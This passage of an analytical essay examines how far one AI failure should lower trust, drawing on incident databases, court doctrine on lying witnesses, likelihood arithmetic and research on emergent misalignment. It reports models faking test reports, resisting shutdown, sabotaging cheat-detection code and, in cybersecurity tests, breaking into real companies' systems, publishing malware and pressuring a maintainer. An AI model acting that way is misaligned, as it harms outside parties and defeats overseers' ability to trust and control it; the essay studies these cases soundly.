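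These collections include people's misuse of AI systems as well as errors by models. Recent additions to the AI Incident Database include cases in which an AI note-taking tool reportedly added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's medical record, and two police officers used Flock's cameras to track women they were involved with. The note-taking case is evidence about the tool's reliability, but the police cases are evidence about the officers and the controls on access, so a count of "incidents involving Flock" would not measure how well its cameras read plates.

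Before a failure can enter a collection, somebody has to notice it, recognise that AI was responsible, keep a record and report it. Whoever maintains the collection then has to find the report, and the event has to fit the collection's definition of an incident. If a third of the failures reaching each of these six stages passed it, one in 729 would enter the collection, not far from the one in 1,000 assumed above.

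Some failures are much more likely to be recorded than others. Mengesha and colleagues rate a shocking reply from an American chatbot as very likely to be recorded, and a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country as very unlikely. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report.

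The collections also contain little information about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools used. Without these, a reader often cannot tell whether the model itself failed or something around it did. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI systems that act with some independence, warns that people seldom report cases where safeguards worked. It also cautions that its counts depend on who publishes. One research site supplied its largest block of records, and companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible.

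The share of failures that get reported also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects in the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but each incident attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that under-reporting is probably much the larger effect. A newer model with fewer entries than its predecessor may therefore be safer, or journalists may have lost interest in that kind of mistake.

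Despite these limits, the collections show that a kind of failure can happen, often give enough detail to judge its severity, and set a minimum for the number of failures. Calculating a failure rate from them also requires a separate estimate of how much people used the system and what share of failures came to light.

### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on a stock exchange can face legal liability for misleading investors, so their own reports might help fill the gaps. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how much these reports contain. From 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026, they matched 307 to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the US securities regulator for the 12 months after the incident.

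Only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%, appeared in the filings as identifiable events. For three more, the company mentioned a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident. In 278 cases the filings contained only general warnings about the same type of technology or harm, and the warnings matched both in 84 of those cases. To check the search, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found nothing they had missed.

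The incidents that did appear mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring its self-driving car unit, Cruise. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI appeared.

Someone deciding how far to trust a model can learn almost nothing from the absence of an incident in a company's filings, because companies left out nearly all the incidents that were already public. These omissions do not show that the companies broke the law. US rules require them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one embarrassing chatbot answer rarely affects the finances of a company like Alphabet. Chincholikar and Chawla also did not search press releases, company blogs or earnings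 calls.

In a larger study, *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. They compared 1,901 incidents with company filings and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them, or 1.7%. They also checked whether the company had disclosed that *type* of risk at all, either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies had done so for 67% of system failures, such as false information and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies mainly disclose risks that could cost them money.

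Both studies leave out companies that do not file with the regulator. OpenAI is the most important omission, since Allmendinger and colleagues linked it to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet. OpenAI's models also have unusually many users and receive heavy press coverage, so that count does not show that they are unusually bad.

### When a clean record means little

The absence of a public failure can also count for less than it seems to. In the example above, a bad model has a 90% chance of getting through its first million uses without a public failure, so a clean record at that point is only 1.1 times as likely from a good model as from a bad one. A rival with one scandal in a billion uses has a much better record, provided that people watched both equally closely. A buyer who switches from the popular model to the obscure one because of the scandal may well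 end up with a worse model.

The number of failures that become public depends as much on scrutiny as on use. *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the criminologists' term "dark figure", meaning crimes that never enter the statistics, to undisclosed misbehaviour by AI systems. It reports that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two disclosed cases, and that Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents. If two developers have equally reliable models but one monitors every sample and the other a fifth of them, the first will find about five times as many failures, and will look about five times worse if both publish what they find.

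A developer that searches thoroughly and publishes the size of the search, as Anthropic did when it scanned 481 million transcripts, makes its record much easier to interpret. Suppose a developer finds and publishes one failure in ten instead of one in 1,000. A clean record after a million uses then favours the good model by about 20,000 to 1 instead of 1.1 to 1. A developer that reports failures honestly therefore gives people a reason to treat the absence of other reports as evidence that the model is reliable.

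Customers and regulators can easily remove this advantage. If they heavily punish every disclosed failure and ignore undisclosed ones, developers do better by looking less hard for failures or keeping quiet about them. Classical economic models of disclosure predict that firms have reason to reveal what they know, because buyers treat silence as a bad sign. But Chincholikar and Chawla cite evidence that managers sometimes withhold or delay bad news, and buyers can't infer much from silence when almost every firm is silent.

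EU aviation rules require people to report safety events, protect those who report from punishment, and require identifying details to be removed, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which suggests a similar approach for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. It says that safe harbours, which protect those who report from some legal consequences, can encourage reporting. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also favoured safe harbours.

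California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither California's law nor the EU's AI Act requires these reports to be made public. The reports may help officials a good deal, but everyone else still has to rely on the news. Publication can also improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

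A fault is as likely to cause errors whether the developer or a newspaper revealed it, so users should apply the same discount for it in either case. Customers and regulators can still penalise concealment more than failure.

### Severe failures

One objection is that a severe failure matters however rare it is. In February 2026, a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread a license plate, and police held an innocent couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The cameras read most plates correctly, but that didn't make the harm to this couple any less serious.

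The objection is right about decisions. A decision should depend roughly on the probability of a failure multiplied by the harm it does. An error that happens once in 100 uses and costs $10 costs an average of 10 cents per use. A disaster that happens once in a million uses and costs $10 million costs an average of $10 per use, or 100 times as much. A user can reasonably give up a model over the rarer failure while still believing that almost every output is fine.

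Severity can also change what a failure shows about the model. Suppose that a good model would do something disastrous once in a trillion uses and a bad one once in a billion, and that such disasters always become public. After a billion uses, the expected number of disasters is 0.001 for the good model and 1 for the bad one, so exactly one disaster favours the bad model by about 370 to 1. An ordinary failure would be almost worthless as evidence after that many uses, because even the good model would probably have had one.

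Severe failures are more likely than mild ones to become public, which distorts the picture of what usually goes wrong. Suppose a model has 10,000 mild failures for every severe one. If half of the severe failures and one in 100,000 of the mild ones make the news, five out of six reported failures will be severe. Readers could easily conclude that most of the model's failures do serious damage, although almost none do.

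The harm an error does also depends on what people do with the output. Roseville's officers must compare the physical plate with the listed one before stopping a car, and the department says none of its 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. In Sherwood, one misread led officers to draw their guns.

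## Whether one lapse shows a general fault

A failure is evidence about how well an AI model does that kind of task, but people often draw wider conclusions. A user may stop trusting a chatbot's recipes after it invents a court case, and a programmer may doubt everything else a coding assistant has reported after it lies about having run a test. This wider distrust makes sense only if whatever caused the failure also affects the other outputs. Courts have argued for centuries about a similar question, which is how jurors should treat the rest of a witness's testimony after catching one false statement.

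### False in one thing, false in everything

The legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything") lets a judge or jury disbelieve all of a witness's testimony because part of it was a lie. Bea (2013), in *Li v. Holder*, an opinion for a US federal appeals court, set out the reasoning, which has four steps:

1. The witness said something false.
2. The witness knew it was false, and it mattered to the case.
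3. A person who knowingly lies about an important matter does not take the oath seriously.
4. The witness is therefore likely to be lying about other things too.

The inference depends mostly on its third step, which treats one act as evidence of a lasting trait. Thomas (1915), in *Bouie v. State*, an Alabama appeal, called a wilful lie "an index to his whole character". An honest mistake doesn't reveal character in this way, so Thomas held that jurors could reject all of a witness's testimony only if they believed the falsehood was deliberate. In *The Santissima Trinidad* (1822), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished minor contradictions, which honest people easily fall into, from false statements about facts the speaker could not have been mistaken about. The second kind of error has a higher likelihood ratio for dishonesty, because honest witnesses often make the first kind but hardly ever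 the second.

Li's case shows that the maxim can extend from one claim to another. Enying Li, a Chinese citizen, sought asylum because, she said, she had suffered a forced abortion and police had detained and beaten her for attending a church in people's homes. She testified that she had not been baptised because newcomers had to wait six to twelve months, but also that she had attended for 19 months. She gave conflicting accounts of when and why she got her passport. The immigration authorities disbelieved the church story and, for that reason, the abortion story too. The appeals court upheld their decision by a majority. Bea reasoned that the same person had told both stories, and added that applicants would otherwise make as many claims as possible in the hope that one escaped contradiction. The second point may be a good reason to deter false claims, but it doesn't make the abortion story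 less probable. Judge Morgan Christen dissented, objecting that the ruling let doubts about one claim count against another.

The second step is also harder to establish than it looks, because conflicting dates can come from confusion or poor memory as well as from lying. Posner (2007), in *Kadia, Henry A. v. Mukasey, Michael*, called the maxim "discredited" and quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who thought it "primitive psychology". An immigration judge had disbelieved Henry Kadia, an asylum seeker from Cameroon, partly because Kadia dated an arrest to 8 January in one account and 28 January in another, more than four years after the event. The judge also suspected Kadia of forging a supporting affidavit, because it and Kadia's own statement both spelled "diehard" as "die heart". Posner found that this spelling is common in Cameroon. He accepted, though, that some slips do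 show that a witness is a liar, and that other oddities in Kadia's evidence might have justified disbelief. Posner and Bea disagree mainly about how readily a judge should treat an inconsistency as a lie, and less about what a proven lie shows.

US appeals courts remain divided over the maxim in asylum cases, according to Fleszar (2017), in *Finding Firm Ground*. The First Circuit had upheld its use seemingly without qualification, while the Seventh, Posner's court, was reluctant to apply it. The Second Circuit had listed five situations in which a judge should hesitate:

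- Independent evidence supports the rest of the testimony.
- The applicant forged a document in order to escape persecution, which may even support the claim.
- The false evidence concerns something wholly incidental to the claim.
- The false statement came in an airport interview, which can frighten people fleeing their own governments.
- The applicant did not know, and had no reason to know, that the evidence was false.

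Even where the maxim applies, jurors may disbelieve a witness but do not have to. Bea's court also refuses to apply it when a claim rests on a provable fact, such as having two children.

Several of these limits also apply to AI models. If a model repeats a false figure from a document that the user supplied, the error is weak evidence about its honesty. If outside mathematicians have verified a proof, the reader does not need to trust the model that wrote it.

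### Gell-Mann amnesia

The legal maxim depends on dishonesty, but another argument for a broad discount requires only incompetence. The novelist Crichton (2002) made it in a speech about the news media. He described a reader who finds a newspaper article on a subject they know well hopelessly wrong, sometimes with cause and effect reversed, then turns the page and reads about foreign affairs as if the rest of the paper were more accurate. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann.

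The argument assumes that the same organisation, with the same habits, produced both articles. The reader spotted the errors in one because they knew the subject, not because the paper covered it unusually badly. The foreign news is therefore probably just as bad, but the reader can't tell.

If a doctor finds that a chatbot gets a third of medical questions wrong, its legal answers may look better only because the doctor knows less law. Testing a model on a subject the reader happens to know is also closer to a random check than judging it by a failure that reaches the news.

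But Crichton's conclusion requires that errors in different subjects share a cause, which he did not show. A newspaper can be poor at physics because it employs no physicists and still print the football scores correctly. Experts may also ask harder questions in their own field. A doctor who asks a chatbot about rare drug interactions and about boiling eggs has tested it harder on medicine than on cooking. Crichton thought the rest of the paper was almost certainly not worth reading, but he offered no data and had promised the audience only "bald assertions". The examples also involve repeated errors, which are much stronger evidence of a general fault than a single error.

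### Bounded distrust

The blogger Scott Alexander argued for a narrower discount in *Bounded Distrust* (2022). Alexander, a liberal who does not trust Fox News, imagines it reporting a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium, with live footage of people running. He would believe the report because, although Fox may be biased, inventing a shooting would go far beyond anything it had done before.

Alexander argues that biased sources follow unwritten rules. Some kinds of misleading statement bring only complaints from the usual critics, while others would cause a scandal that might close the organisation down. A reader who knows these rules can dismiss some of a source's claims and still believe the rest. For example, Alexander thought a Washington Post article had misled readers into believing that Abraham Lincoln was friends with Karl Marx, mostly through literally true sentences. A conservative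 who noticed this could still believe the Post's report that the 2020 election was not fraudulent, because every major institution had scrutinised that claim.

Alexander admits that this skill is hard, and that people without it may be safer distrusting everything than believing everything. *On Bounded Distrust*, a reply, accepts the central idea but warns that the skill is often "anti-inductive", meaning roughly that a pattern can stop working once people rely on it. If readers always believe a certain kind of statement, a source has more to gain from lying in statements of that kind.

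Bounded distrust, which means doubting some of a source's claims while trusting others, works well for AI companies. Exaggerating in a social media post, as OpenAI's staff did in October 2025, leads to an awkward apology. Inventing the support of named mathematicians would be far more damaging, and those mathematicians could expose it within hours. A reader who knew no geometry could therefore doubt the company's posts and still believe its May 2026 announcement.

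Inferring a general fault from one lapse is harder with a model than with an organisation like Fox. Fox has editors, lawyers, a long public record and staff who could lose their careers. A model's limits come from its training, and nobody can work them out from experience of human institutions. A model might refuse to insult a user and yet fake a test result, so users need evidence about which kinds of misbehaviour occur together.

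### Competence and integrity

In the late 1980s the psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston proposed that people treat some failures as more revealing than others because of *cue diagnosticity*, which is how well a piece of behaviour distinguishes between the kinds of person who might have done it. Dishonest people often tell the truth, but honest people seldom lie, so a lie is more diagnostic than a true statement. For ability, success is more diagnostic than failure, because experts sometimes fail at easy tasks but novices almost never succeed at very hard ones.

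*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) offers a similar explanation, taken from Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer (1979). People believe that highly competent individuals can perform at many levels, depending on effort and circumstances, while incompetent ones can't perform above their ability. They also believe that someone with integrity will avoid dishonesty in any situation, while someone without it will behave honestly whenever that pays. People therefore still see someone who has hit one home run as a home run hitter after later strikeouts, and still see someone who has stolen once as an embezzler after years without another theft.

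Likelihood ratios show how much one success or failure should count. Suppose a capable model proves a certain kind of theorem in half of its attempts and an incapable one in 1 of 1,000. A correct proof favours the capable model by 500 to 1, while a failed attempt favours the incapable one by only about 2 to 1, so one success outweighs eight failures. Now suppose a dishonest model fakes half of its test reports, while 1 in 1,000 of an honest model's reports looks fake. One fake-looking report favours dishonesty by 500 to 1, and each true report favours honesty by about 2 to 1, so eight true reports don't outweigh it.

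In two experiments, Kim and colleagues compared apology and denial as ways of repairing trust after an accusation. Apologising restored more trust when the accusation concerned competence, and denial restored more when it concerned integrity. An apology confirms guilt, which does little harm if people treat one poor performance as weak evidence of incompetence, but a lot if they treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of dishonesty. Denial also worked better when later evidence pointed to innocence, and apologising worked better when it pointed to guilt.

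These findings are about how people judge other people and do not establish how often people who lie once will lie again. They also do not cover every failure of competence. If good calculators almost never get a simple sum wrong, one wrong sum is strong evidence that a calculator is bad. Likewise, one failure is strong evidence of a general fault in a model if a good model would very rarely fail that way, which is usually true of dishonesty.

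### Why correct outputs repair error better than deceit

Users would soon catch a model that lies half the time. A *selective deceiver*, which lies only occasionally, is harder to rule out because almost all of its outputs are correct. The first column of the table compares the sound and flawed models from the running example. The second compares a selective deceiver with an honest model that very occasionally produces an output indistinguishable from a lie. In both columns, the user starts with a 5% probability that the model has the fault.

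| | Prone to error | Selective deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with the fault | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failure rate without it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Likelihood ratio of one failure | 100 | 100 |
| Probability of the fault after one failure | 84% | 84% |
| Each correct output multiplies the odds of the fault by | 0.901 | 0.999 |
| Correct outputs needed to cancel the failure | 45 | about 4,650 |
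| Chance that the next output is bad, after one failure | 8.4% | 0.084% |

One failure is equally strong evidence in both columns, but it takes about 100 times as many correct outputs to cancel the evidence of deceit. The number needed is roughly

ln(likelihood ratio of the failure) ÷ difference between the two failure rates,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The likelihood ratio is the same in both columns, but the difference in failure rates falls from about 0.1 to about 0.001. Correct outputs are good evidence against a model that is often wrong and poor evidence against one that is nearly always right.

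In the bottom row, a model suspected of selective deception deserves a discount of less than a tenth of a percentage point on a randomly chosen output, because such a model rarely lies. The suspicion lasts a long time, but it hardly matters for most outputs.

One lie matters more if the model's lies are concentrated in one kind of output. Suppose they all occur in reports about its own work, such as "I ran the tests and they passed", and that these reports make up 1% of its outputs. A deceptive model then falsifies 10% of them. After one lie, the user should give the next such report an 8.4% chance of being false, but the lie gives no reason to discount the model's translations. Checking outputs at random is also inefficient, because only about 46 of the 4,650 checked will be reports on the model's own work. The user could learn as much by checking only 45 such reports.

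Using later correct answers to restore trust assumes that the model lies as often when somebody checks as when nobody does. If it lies only when it can't be caught, an honest model and a deceiver both give correct answers to every question the user can check. The likelihood ratio for each correct answer is then 1, so no number of them will restore trust.

### Whether narrow misbehaviour spreads in AI models

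The legal maxim rests on the assumption that people's character shows in everything they do. Experiments on *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, have tested whether something similar is true of AI models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that the assistant did not mention. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of open-ended questions were misaligned, including some that praised AI rule over humans. The researchers called this spread of misbehaviour beyond the trained task *emergent misalignment*.

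Two other teams in 2025 found a similar spread from *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task. Taylor and colleagues trained models on more than 1,000 examples of cheating on short, harmless tasks, and the models then expressed wishes for power and resisted shutdown. MacDiarmid and colleagues, at Anthropic, gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then used coding tasks from the company's real training process. Once the model had learned to cheat, in 12% of test runs it also tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating.

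The control experiments narrow the broad discount that these results seem to support. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code the same but changed the training requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. In both cases, how far the misbehaviour spread depended on whether the act amounted to a betrayal. The courts make a similar distinction when they require a falsehood to be *wilful*.

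Wrong answers can spread too, however. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with incorrect answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. They then gave each model 320 prompts designed to provoke abuse, stereotyping or harmful advice. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (overtly harmful), the average scores were:

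| Training data | Original models | After bad training | After retraining on correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Code | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

Vaugrante and colleagues generated ten replies to each prompt and counted only the most harmful one, so the scores measure what the models could produce, not how often they produced it. Even so, training on false trivia led to more harmful replies than training on insecure code. This makes the line between incompetence and dishonesty less clear for models than for people. A model trained on hundreds of wrong answers may have learned to mislead, even if each answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

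The researchers in these experiments knew that they had trained the model badly and looked for broad misbehaviour, whereas a user sees one bad output and wants to know whether the model has a broad fault. The answer depends on how often models without such a fault produce the same output. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a broad fault and that such a model cheats on 10% of hard coding tasks. If other models cheat on 2% of these tasks, perhaps because a test is badly written, one case of cheating raises the probability of a broad fault from 0.1% to only 0.5%. If other models cheat on one in 10,000 of these tasks, the same case raises it to 50%. Wrong trivia answers are common in ordinary models, so one of them is almost no evidence of a broad fault, regardless of how training on 800 of them affects a model.

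### Models that contradict themselves

AI models have uneven abilities, as Qwen-3.8-27b did in retail and consulting work, which is a reason to discount only a model's outputs on tasks similar to the one it failed. Some public failures have causes that affect only certain tasks. For example, chatbots famously miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", largely because language models process text in chunks instead of single letters. The error was good evidence about how well they solve spelling puzzles, but very poor evidence about the quality of their summaries.

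A study from October 2026 questions whether narrowly trained models even have a consistent character for a lapse to reveal. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, wrote 175 questions that a consistent model should answer the same way every time. One came from someone who had drunk four beers in two hours and wanted to be told that it was fine to drive home. They put each question to each model 20 times, and another AI model sorted the replies into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If a fraction p₁ of the replies take the first position, p₂ the second and so on, the spread is the entropy

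H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

and e^H gives the effective number of positions. Twenty identical replies give one position, and an even split between two gives two.

Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question (a spread of 0.06). A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code averaged about 2.4 (a spread of 0.89), and it gave five incompatible identities when researchers asked it 20 times who it was. Another model, trained on harmless-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, often answered as Hitler when asked who it was, but it was just as likely to mention Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" This looks more like a strong tendency to bring up one topic than a stable personality.

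Graham and colleagues conclude that many of the deliberately misaligned models that researchers study are broken, and therefore doubtful stand-ins for a coherent, scheming AI. But general damage may explain some of the contradictions in two of their models, since the insecure-code model also lost 16 percentage points on a school mathematics test and a model trained on reward hacks lost 20. The Hitler model, however, lost nothing on that test and still contradicted itself. Choosing the questions also required judgement, although a second AI judge agreed with the first in 92% of cases on whether the replies took one position or several.

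The finding matters less to the discount than it might seem. A model that gives dangerous advice in some samples and sensible advice in others is still unreliable on a wide range of subjects, if the only question is whether its next output will be bad. A broad discount requires that failures on different tasks tend to occur together, which can happen without a character behind them. But without one, users can't predict the failures from a motive, as they can when they distrust a person only on certain matters.

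Asking the model about itself is a poor substitute for testing it. Across 15 versions of GPT-4.1, Vaugrante and colleagues found that models with more harmful behaviour generally rated themselves as more harmful, with a rank correlation of 0.79. But the researchers averaged many answers, and a user who asks only once might get a revealing answer or an irrelevant one. When Graham and colleagues asked the insecure-code model an open question about how it differed from other assistants, one reply mentioned generating malware and another described a special talent for love letters.

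Another result from Graham and colleagues suggests that the spread may be weaker in real products. When they mixed harmless data into the training of models with a political slant on economics, consistency returned to its original level. Developers also train commercial models on varied data rather than on examples of one bad habit. However, Graham and colleagues did not test whether mixing in harmless data removes emergent misalignment, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found broad misbehaviour in a process closer to commercial training.

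### How far a failure should travel

A failure should lower trust in another task or model to the extent that they are likely to share its cause. This can be written as

discount elsewhere = rise in the probability of a fault × link × extra failure rate.

The *link* is the probability that the fault affects the other task or model if this model has it, minus the probability that it does if this model is sound. In the running example, one failure raises the probability of a fault by 79 percentage points, and a fault raises the chance of a wrong answer by 9.9 percentage points. With a link of 1, the discount is the full 7.8 percentage points (0.79 × 9.9). With a link of 0.5, it is 3.9.

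The links in the next table are illustrative guesses. The deceit column covers only outputs where a lie would be useful and hard to detect, such as a model's reports on its own work.

| Next output | Link and discount after an ordinary error | Link and discount after deceit |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same kind of task | 1.0: 7.8 points | 1.0: 7.8 points |
| Same model, similar task | 0.5: 3.9 points | 0.8: 6.3 points |
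| Same model, unrelated task | 0.05: 0.4 points | 0.4: 3.1 points |
| Same developer's other model, same kind of task | 0.3: 2.3 points | 0.2: 1.6 points |

In judging whether a later task is similar to the one the model failed, how the model produces the output matters more than the subject. An invented legal citation gives more reason to doubt the model's next medical citation than its summary of a contract that the user has pasted in. The model has to supply both citations from memory, whereas the text of the contract is in the prompt.

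An ordinary error should barely reduce trust in a model's work on unrelated tasks unless tests show that it fails on both. Deceit should reduce trust across a wider range of tasks, because the fine-tuning experiments show that some kinds of betrayal can spread from one subject to others. Even then, suspicion should apply mainly to outputs where deceiving the user would achieve something. A model that lied about a test deserves more suspicion when it reports that it has backed up a database than when it translates a menu.

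Other models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so an error caused by either may appear in them too. An arithmetic mistake can therefore be better evidence about the arithmetic of another of the developer's models than about the same model's poetry. But models from one family can respond very differently to the same bad training, so a failure in one is weak evidence about how badly another will behave. When Vaugrante and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on the same false trivia, the models' harm scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.80. With insecure code, the mini version scored 0.56 and the smaller nano version 0.21. A failure should usually count for almost nothing against a different developer's model, unless the two models share data, one learned from the other's outputs, or the cause is common to the technology, as it was when models miscounted the letters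 in "strawberry".

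## Lasting disposition or temporary configuration

The running example treats the assistant as permanently sound or flawed, but many real failures depend on something that can change within hours, such as a line of instructions or a faulty server, and the discount should change when it does. A *disposition* is a tendency in the trained model itself that reappears whenever similar conditions return. The *configuration* is what surrounds the trained model in a given use: its tools, software and safeguards, the set-up of any test, and the *system prompt*, which is the standing instructions a company gives the model before a user types anything. A discount for a disposition should last as long as people use that *version*, meaning that particular trained model, while a discount for a bad configuration should end when somebody corrects it.

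### Why most failures need both

A glass breaks in a fall both because it is fragile and because somebody dropped it. It makes sense to ask whether a steel cup would have survived the same fall, and whether the glass would have survived a fall onto carpet, but it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the breakage was due to fragility. The equivalent comparisons for an AI model are to test a different model in the same configuration and the same model in a different configuration.

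How much harm a temporary configuration does depends on the model's lasting disposition. Suppose certain instructions multiply the odds of a bad action by 12. A model that normally misbehaves once in 1,000 uses (odds of 1 to 999) will misbehave in about 1.2% of uses under those instructions. A model that normally misbehaves once in 10 uses (odds of 1 to 9) will misbehave in 57%.

### Three failures from 2025

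In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to people on the social network X with antisemitic posts, some of which praised Adolf Hitler. In a public apology, xAI blamed an update to the software around the chatbot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. Grok had run for 16 hours with outdated instructions not to fear offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible and removed them.

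Those experiments are good evidence that the posts would not have appeared without the instructions, but they don't show that any model would have praised Hitler when told to be blunt and match the tone of a conversation. Someone using Grok elsewhere, without those instructions, had little reason to expect antisemitic answers. A company planning to write its own provocative instructions for Grok had more reason to expect them.

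OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said several changes had combined badly, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The company first edited the system prompt, which reduced the problem, and then restored the previous version. Because the fault came from training, it was a disposition, but only of the updated version. The extra discount should therefore have ended when OpenAI withdrew that version, even though the product was still called GPT-4o.

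In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic traced the decline to three overlapping infrastructure bugs, and the trained models had not changed. One bug sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The system tended to keep sending a user to the same group of servers, so some people got a run of bad answers while others saw none. Counting each bad answer as separate evidence would therefore have exaggerated the problem.

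The date of an output matters in such a case. Anyone who had kept code Claude wrote during the affected weeks had reason to check it, even after the repair. Those bugs were no reason to trust Claude's later code less, though a cautious customer might still have considered how long Anthropic took to find them.

### The Claude incidents of 2026

In each of the 2025 cases, the developer could identify something it had changed. A set of incidents in 2026 was much harder to diagnose, and Anthropic revised its explanation within six weeks.

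After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a model had entered an outside organisation's real systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth case among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

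All four happened in exercises where the model had to retrieve information hidden on a fictional company's network. The prompts stated the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products.

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository for the Python programming language. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
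- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of the fictional target. In the most aggressive run it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut that machine down. It went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped when it recognised the company's name.
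- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It then broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's private information.

In July Anthropic judged these events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. In most of their written reasoning, the models had described the systems they reached as part of the exercise. That seemed an understandable mistake, because they had wrongly been told they were offline. If that explanation had been complete, closing the connection would have removed most of the reason to discount the models' later correct outputs.

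Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, blamed weak security and two faults in the models, which the September assessment examined in detail. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is already doing. The other was *recklessness*, a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

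Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the run, one result at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model's reasoning in the original run had clearly done so for 1%. This was the clearest evidence of bias, because it showed that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs but seldom did when recognising them would have interfered with the task.

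A separate incident further weakened the operational explanation. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one security challenge 122 times and found unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had enabled internet access deliberately, rather than leaving a connection open by mistake. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs, while all the other models together did so in one of 79. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

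Most of the detailed evidence about these incidents comes from Anthropic and AISI, both of which had a part in the failures they were investigating. Both have agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, transcripts and other access for a separate investigation. Anthropic's revision still deserves some credit because it replaced an explanation that suited the company with one that did not.

### Changing the conditions

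To find out what the models had been responding to, Anthropic edited the transcripts and reran the models from points shortly before they did harm. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was taking part in the exercise. The table gives the share of reruns in which the model went on to interact with the company's system.

| Added to the transcript | Any interaction | Changing data, scanning or trying to get past a login |
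|---|---|---|
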